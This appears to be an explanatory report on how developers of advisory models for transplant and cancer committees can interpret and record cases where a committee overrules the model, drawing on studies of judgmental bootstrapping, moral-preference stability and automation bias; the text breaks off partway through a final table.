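# How an advisory model should learn when a committee overrules it

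## What the model predicts and what an overruling can mean

An advisory model is a computer program that recommends a decision which people remain free to reject. Some learn from a committee's past decisions and predict what it would decide in a new case. Suppose a transplant committee has one kidney and two candidates. The model recommends the patient who has waited longer and stands to gain more years of life. After talking for a few minutes, the committee overrules the model and gives the kidney to the other patient, who has three young children. The committee may give more weight to children than the model does, and might still do so after careful reflection. Or it may never have reached the page of the file showing that the recipient's immune system will probably reject the organ. The model's developers see the same log entry in either case.

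### Predicting a committee and predicting an outcome

*Oesophageal cancer multi-disciplinary tool* (Thavanesan, Naiseh and colleagues, 2025) describes a real model of this kind. In Britain, a team of specialists meets to choose the treatment for each patient with cancer of the oesophagus. The researchers used 953 cases from Southampton to fit standard statistical models that predict the team's choice from facts it routinely considers, such as age, fitness and the stage of the tumour. They then tested the models on 978 cases from Oxford. The best model had an area under the curve of 0.894. Roughly, this means that when one patient received a given treatment and another did not, the model rated the first as more likely to receive it about 89% of the time.

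A model learns from past cases, each with an answer attached, called its label. In the Southampton model, the label is the team's decision. The same researchers built a second model that predicts how long palliative patients will survive, and its label is the time from diagnosis to death or last follow-up. If the team chose badly in 2015, the first model learns the bad choice as the correct answer, whereas a recorded death does not depend on anyone's judgment. Thavanesan and colleagues deliberately chose to "map the current MDT" (the multidisciplinary team) rather than the best decision, because specialists in this cancer have no agreed measure of the best decision. Survival is easy to measure, but some patients care more about other things.

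A system's form doesn't reliably show whether it predicts a committee's decisions or patients' outcomes. Kolbinger and Kather (2026), in *Agentic AI for interdisciplinary clinical decision support in high-stakes care*, describe a simulated liver transplant committee by Hasjim and colleagues, in which four AI agents play a hepatologist, a surgeon, a cardiologist and a social worker. Although the system resembles a committee, the accuracy that Hasjim and colleagues report across 8,412 cases, 94.9% at six months and 92.0% at one year, is for predicting whether a transplant would bring a survival benefit. By contrast, *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* compares language models with the decisions of a real board, and expressly does not treat agreement as a sign of clinical correctness.

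A developer can therefore train the model to predict the committee's actual decision or the later outcome. A third possible target is the committee's considered judgment, meaning what it would decide if it were informed, unhurried and free of biases it would reject.

### Artificial Improved Democracy

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) makes the fullest case for that third target. Its argument starts with a kidney surgeon's account of a call at 3 a.m. A car crash had killed a donor, and the surgeon had a few minutes to decide which patient would get the kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others.

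A hospital ethics committee ought to do better, and the two philosophers grant that it often has better conditions. But its members rarely have time to review all the relevant information, and meetings are often too short for everyone to give their view. Some members are heard more than others whose views are just as sound, and groupthink is a danger. The experts' values may also differ from those of the public that pays for the hospital. Cancer teams face similar time pressure. Thavanesan and colleagues cite a 2017 review by the charity Cancer Research UK, which found that British teams had two to three minutes per case on average.

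Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a method, Artificial Improved Democracy, for predicting the moral judgments people would make without ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion or bias. They take this list from the complaints people make about each other's moral judgments, so the method corrects those judgments by standards people accept. As a precedent, they cite Justice Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

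Researchers first survey the public, doctors and administrators about which features of a patient should influence who gets a kidney. In early surveys, nearly everyone accepted urgency, waiting time and the likelihood of success, and the vast majority ruled out race, gender, religion and wealth. Opinion split over dependents and criminal records. The researchers then edit the list to make it clearer and remove overlap, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the result with new participants. Next they construct pairs of patients in which some features favor one patient and some favor the other, and ask who should get the kidney. Participants can also choose to flip a coin, which shows which differences they consider too small to matter. A machine-learning program uses these answers to build a model of each participant, which the researchers test on further cases and refine.

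In the last part, correction, researchers can hide the features that people reject and look for stand-ins, such as postal codes, that still convey race or wealth. They can give participants more information and measure how much their answers change. They can also vary the number of features they show, since a person who weighs something heavily only when shown nine features at once may be confused. The two philosophers admit that they have not tested all of this. They claim only that the corrected prediction is evidence of what is right, since even ideal judges could be mistaken.

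In the 3 a.m. case, the surgeon leans towards patient A and runs a model of the surgeon's own judgments in hundreds of earlier conflicts. The surgeon still makes the decision, but can be more confident if the model agrees. If it disagrees, the surgeon has reason to "stop and reflect more" and perhaps to consult the ethics committee, if there is time.

All of that concerns what the surgeon should do. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write little about what the model should learn from the same disagreement, beyond the last of their seven steps, which is to improve the model by applying it to new scenarios. A mismatch between the model's prediction and a person's answer counts against the model while researchers are building it, but against the surgeon once the surgeon is using it. The reason for the switch is that the survey answers came from someone less tired and hurried than the surgeon on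 the phone. A committee's conditions, though, fall somewhere between those of the survey and the phone call. The proposal also has no rule for a surgeon who stops to reflect and still rejects the advice. It doesn't settle how to model a group either. They would combine models of individuals, but they note that there are several competing ways to do so.

### Two lessons, and two cases that fit neither

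An overruling can be evidence of model error, meaning that the recommendation departed from the right answer, however one defines that. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give an example of how such an error might arise. Many people see having five children as a reason to give a parent the kidney, but perhaps not if that parent has been convicted of child abuse. A model that adds up fixed weights will miss this. The remedy is to change the model and let the committee's decision stand.

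An overruling can also mean that the committee missed or misjudged something. In this report, "committee oversight" means this kind of mistake, not supervision. When it happens, someone should reopen the case and leave the model unchanged. If developers treat a committee oversight as a model error, the model learns the committee's mistake and may recommend it next time. If they treat a model error as a committee oversight, they press the committee to give up a correct decision, and the model keeps making the same error.

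Disagreements sometimes lead committees to change their minds. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared an IBM program with the cancer board of a hospital in Bengaluru on 638 breast cancers. The program was not a model of that board, and the board had made its original decisions without it, so the board had not strictly overruled the program. The board later reviewed the cases of disagreement again, blinded. It changed its decision in 63% of them, according to *Computer program achieves high concordance in tumor board test*, Targeted Oncology's report from the 2016 conference where Somashekhar first presented the results.

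The 63% combines, in unknown proportions, real mistakes by the board, changes in medicine since its first decisions, and the board's ordinary inconsistency. The board had first decided some of these cases up to two years earlier, and the second look was meant to allow for treatments and guidelines that had appeared since. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, adds that only the disagreements went back to the board. The board might well have changed its mind on some of the other cases too, but nobody asked it to reconsider them, so agreement could only rise or stay level. It rose from 73% to 93%. Somashekhar said that the study was not designed to evaluate why the differences occurred.

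The two lessons do not cover cases where the committee knew something that nobody gave the model. Lin, Pokorny and colleagues (2016), in *Computational prediction of multidisciplinary team decision-making for adjuvant breast cancer drug therapies*, found that a team's decisions on chemotherapy departed from the guidelines in a way that its decisions on hormone treatment did not. They suspect factors missing from the data, such as patients' preferences or the resources available. Retraining on the same data is a bad remedy. If several patients of about seventy decline chemotherapy for private reasons, a model with no record of those reasons may learn to recommend chemotherapy less often at that age. The model has to be given the missing fact, but in oesophageal cancer even the team may lack it, since Thavanesan and colleagues note that patients' wishes typically emerge only in clinic, after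 the meeting.

Missing facts and model errors can be hard to tell apart from outside. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation*, a review, reports that an early version of the simulated liver committee failed to identify important factors such as a lack of social support or severe heart and lung disease. This was a model error if the case summaries contained those facts, and a fault in the summaries if they did not.

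A committee may also overrule the model because standards have changed. Guidelines long treated chemotherapy before and after surgery as equivalent to chemoradiotherapy before surgery for operable cancer of the lower oesophagus. Then ESOPEC, a German trial of 438 patients, found a median survival of 66 months with chemotherapy and 37 months with chemoradiotherapy, as *Highlights of ASCO 2024* reports. *Select updates from ASCO and ESMO 2024 for gastrointestinal cancer care* reports a much smaller gap at three years, when 57.4% and 50.7% of patients, respectively, were alive. Southampton had used chemoradiotherapy relatively often, and a model of its decisions up to 2022 will reproduce that habit. A team that rejects such advice today has missed nothing. The model is out of date, even though it predicts quite faithfully what the team used to do.

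A real shift in moral standards is harder to date than a trial result, and it can look like noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 members of the public to choose between pairs of hypothetical kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came back twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Some participants relied increasingly on the feature they cared about most. They could have been getting tired, which a model should ignore, or settling on a view, which it should follow. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell the two apart from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

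### An invented committee

In an invented example, a committee decides 200 cases a year, or 1,000 in five years. This is a modest load. *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants* reports that the University of California, San Francisco, evaluated 4,331 adults for liver transplants between 2012 and 2023, or about 360 a year. Each case in the example has two options, and being right means matching the committee's considered judgment. The model is right in 85% of cases. The committee's first decision, made without the model's influence, is right in 90%.

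The 90% is an assumption, but a 10% error rate falls within the range of inconsistency that Keswani and colleagues measured. Their results are only a rough guide, because they studied lay people and hypothetical patients, and because someone can be consistent and wrong. The calculation also assumes that the committee's errors are independent of the model's, so the committee is no more likely to err on cases the model gets wrong than on others. Multiplying the rates gives four groups of cases.

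| Who is right | Share of cases | Cases in five years | Overruling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.85 × 0.90 | 765 | No |
| Only the committee | 0.15 × 0.90 | 135 | Yes |
| Only the model | 0.85 × 0.10 | 85 | Yes |
| Neither | 0.15 × 0.10 | 15 | No |

There are thus 220 overrulings, or 44 a year. The committee is more accurate than the model, but the model is right in 85 of them, nearly two in five. Developers who treat every overruling as a model error will therefore teach the model the right answer in 135 cases and the wrong one in 85. If the committee's first decision always stands, it gets 100 cases wrong over the five years. Someone who could tell which side was right in each overruling would reduce that to 15. In those 15 cases the committee and the model are both wrong, and since there are only two options, they agree and no overruling occurs.

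Independence is the most generous of these assumptions. Random errors, such as a slip at the end of a long meeting, may well fall on different cases for the committee than for the model. Systematic errors recur in the same kind of case, and a model that learns from a committee's decisions can learn to make the same errors. In the extreme, all 100 of the committee's errors are among the model's 150, which leaves only 50 overrulings, and the committee is right in all of them.

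## Choosing what the model should learn to predict

Whether an overruling means the model made a mistake depends on its target, which is what the developers wanted it to predict. In the case where the committee gave the kidney to the parent of three, the model was wrong if its target was the committee's vote, whatever the committee's reasons. If the target was the committee's considered judgment, we don't yet know whether the model was wrong, since the committee may not have read the page about organ rejection. If the target was how long the transplanted kidney would last, the developers will have to wait years for the outcome, and they will learn it only for the patient who received the kidney.

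| Target | Data the developers need | What an overruling proves |
|---|---|---|
| The actual vote | Past votes, with the facts the committee had | The model mispredicted the vote; the committee may still have chosen badly |
| The considered judgment | Judgments made under good conditions, or the same cases judged under several conditions | Nothing by itself, since either side may be wrong |
| A later outcome | Follow-up of past cases | Nothing until the outcome arrives, and often little even then |

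### Predicting the vote

Votes are the easiest data to get, because most hospitals and universities already have them on file. If the model learns to predict votes, every overruling is a model error by definition, but the model may not need repair. Suppose that in one kind of case the committee favors the parent four times in five, and nothing in the file explains the exceptions. The best possible model recommends the parent every time, and the committee overrules it in a fifth of those cases. If the model is calibrated, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence come true, its probabilities already account for these overrulings, and more training on the same facts won't help.

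The odd vote may be a slip. If so, the vote target penalizes the model for matching the committee's considered judgment. Psychologists have built a method on this possibility, called judgmental bootstrapping. They fit a formula to a person's past judgments and then use it in that person's place. The formula often predicts outcomes better than the person does, even though it is fitted without data on outcomes. Henry Wallace, later vice president of the United States, suggested as early as 1923 that formulas could reveal what was on the minds of people who judged corn.

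*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) gives the usual explanation. A clinician who is bored, tired, ill or distracted may judge identical cases differently on different days, and these random errors can only lower accuracy. A formula gives the same answer for the same facts, so it keeps the clinician's policy without the daily variation.

To test this, Goldberg used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis and had filled in the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that yields 11 scores. The psychologists saw only the scores and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to reproduce the ratings as closely as possible. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses,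 where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The typical formula's correlation was 0.31, and 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists 72% of the time.

A formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46, a small gain. Goldberg's algebra shows why the gain isn't larger, using four numbers: how well a weighted sum predicts the diagnoses (0.46), how well one predicts the psychologist's ratings (0.77), how closely those two sums agree (0.68), and how closely the psychologist's departures from the formula track something real that a weighted sum misses (0.08).

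Formula's accuracy: 0.68 × 0.46 ≈ 0.31

Psychologist's accuracy: 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.08 × √(1 − 0.46²) × √(1 − 0.77²) ≈ 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29

The second figure matches the measured 0.28 apart from rounding. Departing from their own formulas lowered the psychologists' accuracy by about 0.07, and the knowledge in those departures raised it by about 0.05. A developer who replaces a judge with a formula therefore loses some real expertise along with the errors the judge makes on bad days, and improves accuracy only if those errors did more harm than the expertise did good.

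The psychologist Robyn Dawes tried the method on an actual committee in 1971, in a study he describes in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The University of Oregon's psychology faculty rated 111 graduate students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). For each student, Dawes had a standard admissions test score, undergraduate grades, and a measure of their college's selectivity. The admissions committee's average ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, while a formula fitted to the committee's ratings reached 0.25.

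This study is the closest to an advisory model for a committee, but it is weak evidence. The committee had kept changing its rating scale, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to measure the committee's accuracy. With so few students, the correlation of 0.19 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.24 to 0.56. In addition, the faculty could rate only students the committee had admitted, a problem known as selective labels.

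### What the formula actually captures

Dawes at first explained the result much as Goldberg did, but retracted that explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing, "I was wrong." Dawes had come to doubt whether the experts' weights mattered at all. An assistant generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction of each feature, so that better grades, for instance, always counted in an applicant's favor. On the Oregon students, the random formulas averaged 0.39 and equal weights reached 0.48, compared with 0.25 for the formula fitted to the committee. On Goldberg's patients, the random formulas reached 0.30 and equal weights 0.34, compared with 0.31 for the formulas fitted to the psychologists.

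Much of the gain from bootstrapping may therefore come from adding up relevant facts consistently, whatever weights they are given. A model that predicts outcomes better than its committee hasn't necessarily captured the committee's policy.

This matters a great deal when the policy itself is at stake. Dawes points out that two formulas with quite different weights can agree closely. If one counts waiting time double and the other counts expected benefit double, their scores have a correlation of 0.80 when the two features are unrelated. If both features also follow a bell curve, the formulas choose different patients in about 20% of pairs, and in every one of those pairs one patient has waited longer while the other stands to gain more. Such differences may hardly matter for forecasting grades, but a transplant committee exists largely to settle them.

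Later studies found a modest average benefit. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from diagnosis to weather forecasting. On average, the formulas' correlations with the right answer were 0.07 higher than the judges', and in about four-fifths of the tasks the formula did at least as well as the judge. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and across 14 medical tasks it was zero. Kaufmann and Wittmann do not consider the differences by field or expertise clearly established, and correcting for measurement error raised their estimates considerably. Still, a hospital that models its own specialists should not count on much improvement.

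How the facts are coded can also determine whether people or their formulas predict better. In a study of 43 bank loan officers who predicted bankruptcies, Libby found that 77% of the officers beat their own formulas. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the formulas beat the officers.

### Why systematic errors survive

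Bootstrapping removes random errors, but it leaves systematic ones in place and can even make them worse. The invented committee decides 1,000 cases in five years and gets 100 wrong. Suppose a model has enough data to learn the committee's majority choice in each kind of case. If the 100 errors fall evenly across all kinds, the majority choice is right for every kind, and the model makes no errors.

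Now suppose that the committee habitually undervalues waiting time, and that all 100 errors fall among 125 cases that depend on it. Because the majority choice in those cases is wrong, the model gets all 125 wrong, including the 25 that the committee got right. The committee's error rate is 10% in both versions, while the model's is zero in the first and 12.5% in the second. Goldberg quotes a 1965 book by Cronbach and Gleser, which warns that if judges share a misconception about what some piece of information is worth, a model of them will weight it wrongly too.

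Committees also have less random error to remove than individuals do, because pooling opinions already removes some. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average reached 0.35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical formula. A formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33.

A real committee probably falls between a single psychologist and this average. Its members pool their views, but they sit in the same rushed meeting, read the same summary and listen to the same forceful colleague, so they may all make the same mistakes. Pooling their votes can't correct those mistakes, but a model fitted to several years of meetings might, as long as the mistakes vary from one meeting to the next. If the same colleague dominates every meeting, the model will learn that colleague's views as the committee's policy.

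### Whether a model can exceed its committee

Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, object to a clinical ethics system that Meier and colleagues proposed. The system recommends a course of action and displays the weight it gives to values such as the patient's autonomy and the patient's good. Because it would learn solely from the verdicts of ethics committees, the philosophers argue, it could at best emulate them. It might help when there is no time to consult a committee, but nobody could reasonably expect it to be right more often than one.

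This objection is too strong as a general rule. Goldberg's formulas learned only from the psychologists' ratings, and most of them were more accurate than the psychologists. A model of an ethics committee could likewise be more reliable than the committee if it did not reproduce errors due to fatigue or haste. The objection does hold for every error the committee makes consistently, and the evidence on experts and on averaged judgments does not suggest that the possible gain is large.

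Demaree-Cotton and colleagues consider one reply, which is to train the system on the verdicts of many committees. They grant that this would probably do better than any single committee. It would dilute the quirks of a committee that is, say, unusually reluctant to stop treatment, but it would not remove a mistake common to the whole profession.

Their other worry is that the trade-offs that are right in easy cases may not carry over to hard ones. The training cases that Meier and colleagues cite have fairly obvious answers. It is easy to approve painful emergency surgery that will very likely save an unconscious adult, but much harder to say whether a child should spend three months in painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. Bootstrapping does little to answer this worry, because Goldberg tested the formulas on new patients of the same kind.

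Goldberg could show that the formulas were better because the patients had diagnoses to check against. An ethics committee's cases have no comparable record of the right answer, so developers would need an independent estimate of the committee's considered judgment to show that a model had improved on the committee.

### Estimating the considered judgment

Nobody can observe a considered judgment directly, so researchers have to estimate it from how people's answers change with conditions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose varying the information and the number of features, and researchers could also vary the time allowed.

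Suppose 60% of panels prefer the parent of three after three minutes with a summary. With thirty minutes and the same summary, 45% do, and with thirty minutes and the whole file, 30% do. Most informed and unhurried panels then favor the other patient, and developers could use that preference as the label for the case, even if most ordinary votes went to the parent.

Developers can't run every case this way, so they need a model that carries the lesson over to new cases. A common starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing patient A over patient B are a sum over features:

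log-odds of A = Σ weight × (A's value − B's value)

Developers could let each weight depend on the conditions, for example as a base value plus one adjustment for time and another for information. They would estimate the adjustments from the varied cases, then predict each new case with time and information set to the highest levels tested, since predictions beyond those levels would be guesswork. If a child adds 0.6 to the log-odds after three minutes and 0.3 after thirty, the longest time tested, the model would use 0.3.

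The developers also have to decide which conditions are better, and the remedies can conflict. Showing fewer features may reduce confusion, but it withholds information. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hold that new information improves a judgment if it is relevant and the participants see it as relevant.

People's inconsistency makes all of this harder to measure. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six pairs across sessions, changing the order of the patients and features. The larger of their two studies had 52 participants. Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. Based on the reported averages and spread, two randomly chosen answers from the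 same person on the same controversial pair would differ roughly one time in five. A single vote on such a case is therefore a poor label, although some training methods are designed for noisy labels.

Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and found that people reversed their choices more often when those weights put the two patients nearly level. Haste doesn't seem to explain the reversals, since answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer, on one pair 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1. The number of features didn't explain much either. Participants were 99% consistent on an easy pair that differed in five features and 86% to 88% consistent on the controversial pairs, which also differed in five. This counts somewhat against the idea that long lists confuse people, but the study never tested lists as long as the nine features in Sinnott-Armstrong and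 Skorburg's example.

When the choice between two patients is close, an overruling is weak evidence of anything. Removing random errors also helps least in these cases, because a person who sees the two patients as nearly equal loses little by choosing either.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about how they reason through such pairs. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. They said which features should count and then talked through three pairs of patients. Each person's first pair set two features that they cared about against each other. The other two were pairs on which Boerstler's participants had often switched, and the interviewees split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

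Four of the 20 changed an opinion during the conversation. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their judgments, and some of them said more information might change their minds.

Half of the interviewees also used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot represent exactly. One treated patients with one child the same as patients with two, because losing a parent is an enormous loss in either case. Several counted waiting time only after about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. If a committee consistently follows such a rule, a model built on weighted sums will treat its overrulings as random error.

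It is unclear how often this would happen, because Keswani and colleagues did not fit models to the interviews. Dawes found that weighted sums approximate other rules well as long as increasing a feature always pushes the decision in the same direction, whatever the other features are. Thresholds mostly meet that condition, but the case of the parent convicted of child abuse does not, because having children may no longer count in that parent's favor.

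People may have changed their minds because they form part of their view while explaining it. If so, researchers who ask for a considered judgment may help to create it, and two equally careful discussions of the same case could lead to different judgments. Such a case has no single considered judgment for the model to match. Developers would do better to label it a tie than to force an answer, and if the model and the committee disagree on it, neither is wrong.

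### Predicting an outcome

A model can learn things from outcomes that no committee knew. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues describe a program that learned to detect lung cancer from scans. Its training data included early scans on which radiologists had seen no cancer but which later information showed to be cancerous. The program could therefore learn from the radiologists' misses, and it outperformed them.

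A 1972 study by Einhorn, which Dawes also describes, shows how much can depend on the target. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died, and recorded their observations before rating the severity of the disease. The ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients survived, but the observations did predict survival once Einhorn combined them in a formula fitted to survival times. The doctors had recorded useful information but combined it badly. Bootstrapping, which fits the formula to the doctors' ratings instead, would not have helped. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the gain from it in this study at −0.01.

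Committees rarely care only about the outcomes someone has measured. Dawes writes that an admissions committee would like to predict something like "professional self-actualization", which nobody has defined well and which would take at least twenty years to assess. He defends using the faculty ratings as a stand-in because the faculty's impressions largely determine what job a student gets, but a committee could reasonably care about more than the jobs its graduates get.

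A transplant program has the same problem. It can measure how long a kidney lasts more easily than whether the choice was fair to those who had waited longest. If a committee knowingly accepts a few years less of kidney survival for the sake of three children, its decision will look like a mistake when judged by a model of kidney survival, even though the committee overlooked nothing.

Chance also limits how much a single outcome can show. Even the best possible weighting of the three facts about the Oregon students, chosen with hindsight, correlated only 0.54 with their later ratings, leaving about 70% of the variation unexplained. So one admitted student dropping out is very little evidence that the committee should have listened to the model.

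Developers can also split the problem and use a different target for each part. Dawes describes how this settled a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets. Opponents said the new bullets would cause far worse injuries, and each side brought ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. Their answers came down to stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three goals. The policymakers could not agree on how much each goal should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the one in use and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

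A transplant model could follow the same plan. Developers would train one part on outcomes, to forecast how long each patient would keep the kidney, and another on considered judgments, to learn how much weight to give those years relative to waiting time or priority for children. A committee might overrule the model because it disagrees with either part. If a surgeon expects the organ to fail sooner than forecast, follow-up may show who was right, but it can't settle a disagreement about how much priority children should get. Developers can't tell from the vote alone which part the committee disputes, so they also need its reasons.

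## Recording an overruling so that it can be learned from

A record must include more than the model's recommendation and the committee's vote to show why the committee gave the kidney to the parent of three. Someone has to make this record at the time, because members soon forget what they thought before the discussion and developers replace old versions of the model.

### What to write down

The most valuable item to record is each member's own judgment, entered privately before the advice appears, because nothing else shows what the committee would have decided in that case without the model. The record should also include the final vote and its margin, because one tired member could have changed the outcome of a 4–3 decision but not a 7–0 one.

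Developers should record the vote together with the probability the model gave that the committee would accept its recommendation. An overruling is no surprise when that probability was 55%, but if the model is calibrated, the committee should reject only about one in twenty of its 95% recommendations. The record should also include the model's version number, because a later version may no longer give the same advice. Developers should also save the exact facts the model received. Otherwise nobody can tell whether it lacked a fact or had it and gave it too little weight.

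To record why it overruled the model, a committee can borrow categories from banking. In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, sorts overrides of credit scores into three types. A policy override follows a special rule that the bank has set for certain applications. An informational override rests on something the model doesn't know, such as an applicant's large deposits at the bank. An intuitive override rests on a gut feeling.

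A hospital needs at least two more categories, for doubtful data and for postponed decisions. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode 59.6% of them, and the reason they chose most often was that they would repeat the measurement. Users who gave that reason had not necessarily rejected the recommended treatment, so a developer would be wrong to count their overrides as disagreements about it.

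Here is a record of the kidney case with invented details, assuming that nobody read the page about organ rejection.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | One kidney, patient A or patient B |
| Model | Version 3.2 |
| Facts the model received | Age, waiting time, expected benefit, antibody test, number of children |
| Recommendation | Patient A, 81% |
| Advice shown? | Yes, after the private judgments |
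| Private judgments | Members 1, 3 and 6 for A; members 2, 4, 5 and 7 for B |
| Final vote | B, by 5 to 2; member 6 switched from A to B |
| Time and documents | 4 minutes; all seven opened the summary, nobody opened the antibody report |
| Type of reason | Policy: priority for parents of young children |
| Reason in the committee's words | "Three children under ten and no other adult at home" |
| Fact the model lacked | B is the only adult in the household (social worker's note) |

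Given this record, the developers should consider telling the model whether a parent is raising children alone. Meanwhile, someone should phone the surgeon, because the committee chose patient B without opening the antibody report. Most members recorded a private preference for B before they saw the advice, so the committee wasn't simply reacting against the model.

### How advice shifts the judgment

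Without the private judgments, developers would compare the model with votes it had influenced. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured this influence in ten readers from the British breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first judged 60 cases alone, then six weeks later judged the same cases with a commercial AI program that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included many of the program's mistakes: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 cases without cancer that it had marked.

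The readers caught a median of 71% of the 14 cancers the program missed when they worked alone, but only 39% when they used the program. The typical reader therefore shared the program's mistake in 29% of these cases when working alone and in 61% when using it. A developer who saw only the second set of readings would see about twice as much agreement with the program's mistakes as the readers showed on their own.

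Deference may not explain the whole drop. The readers' median specificity (the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39% on the 14 cases that the program had wrongly marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided, but only two did so with the program, even though it displayed three prompts.

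In both groups of cases, the readers raised fewer suspicions in the second round. They may have left some of the searching to the program, which would fit the eye-tracking finding that their eyes paused slightly less often on cancers the program had missed. But everyone read unaided first and nobody did a second unaided reading, so the results would look similar if the readers had simply become less inclined to raise suspicions. The researchers describe the work as a pilot study.

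An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In a study from Milan, readers followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

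People can sway a judgment more than software does. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first reader was wrong, second readers' odds of reaching the correct final decision were about twice as high if the wrong opinion came from an AI as if it came from a human. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because it raised more false alarms. The influence of other people's opinions is a reason for a committee to collect private judgments before the discussion as well as before the model's advice.

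### When rejecting advice takes more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra work discourages people from rejecting advice. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the correct one.

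Participants who had to type in a correction accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66% for the others. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

A committee that has to explain only its rejections has a similar incentive to agree. It could instead give a one-line reason in every case, which takes more time but makes agreeing as much work as rejecting. Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge the suggestions and others correct the ones flagged as wrong. In a hospital, the committee could vote and a secretary could write up the reason afterwards.

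The type of error mattered more than the extra typing. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. A committee may likewise notice a wrong age in the file but miss that the model gives slightly too little weight to waiting time. If so, obvious errors will be overrepresented in the overrulings.

Participants who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, so a committee's overruling rate may change when its membership does. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions changed people's answers. Its participants also had no particular expertise in emissions, whereas a hospital committee has expertise in the cases it judges.

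Beck and colleagues cite Fort and Sagot, who found that people make more systematic errors when they start from a computer's suggestions and more random ones when they work alone. Systematic errors are the kind a model learns from its committee. If the model's advice influenced a committee decision and developers then train on it, that decision is a contaminated label. Over many rounds, such labels can entrench the model's mistakes.

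Asking members whether the advice swayed them is a poor substitute for recording their private judgments. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had 18 clinicians label the medical terms in patients' notes. When software had filled in some labels beforehand, the clinicians accepted some improper ones and added fewer of their own, yet in exit surveys they said they had been thorough.

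### More agreement without a better model

Deference can make a model look better without changing it. When the invented committee judges all 1,000 cases for itself, it overrules the model 220 times. If it instead adopted the advice without examining it in a random half of the cases and judged the rest as before, it would overrule the model about 110 times.

| Over five years | Judges every case | Adopts half unexamined |
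|---|---|---|
| Overrulings | 220 | 110 |
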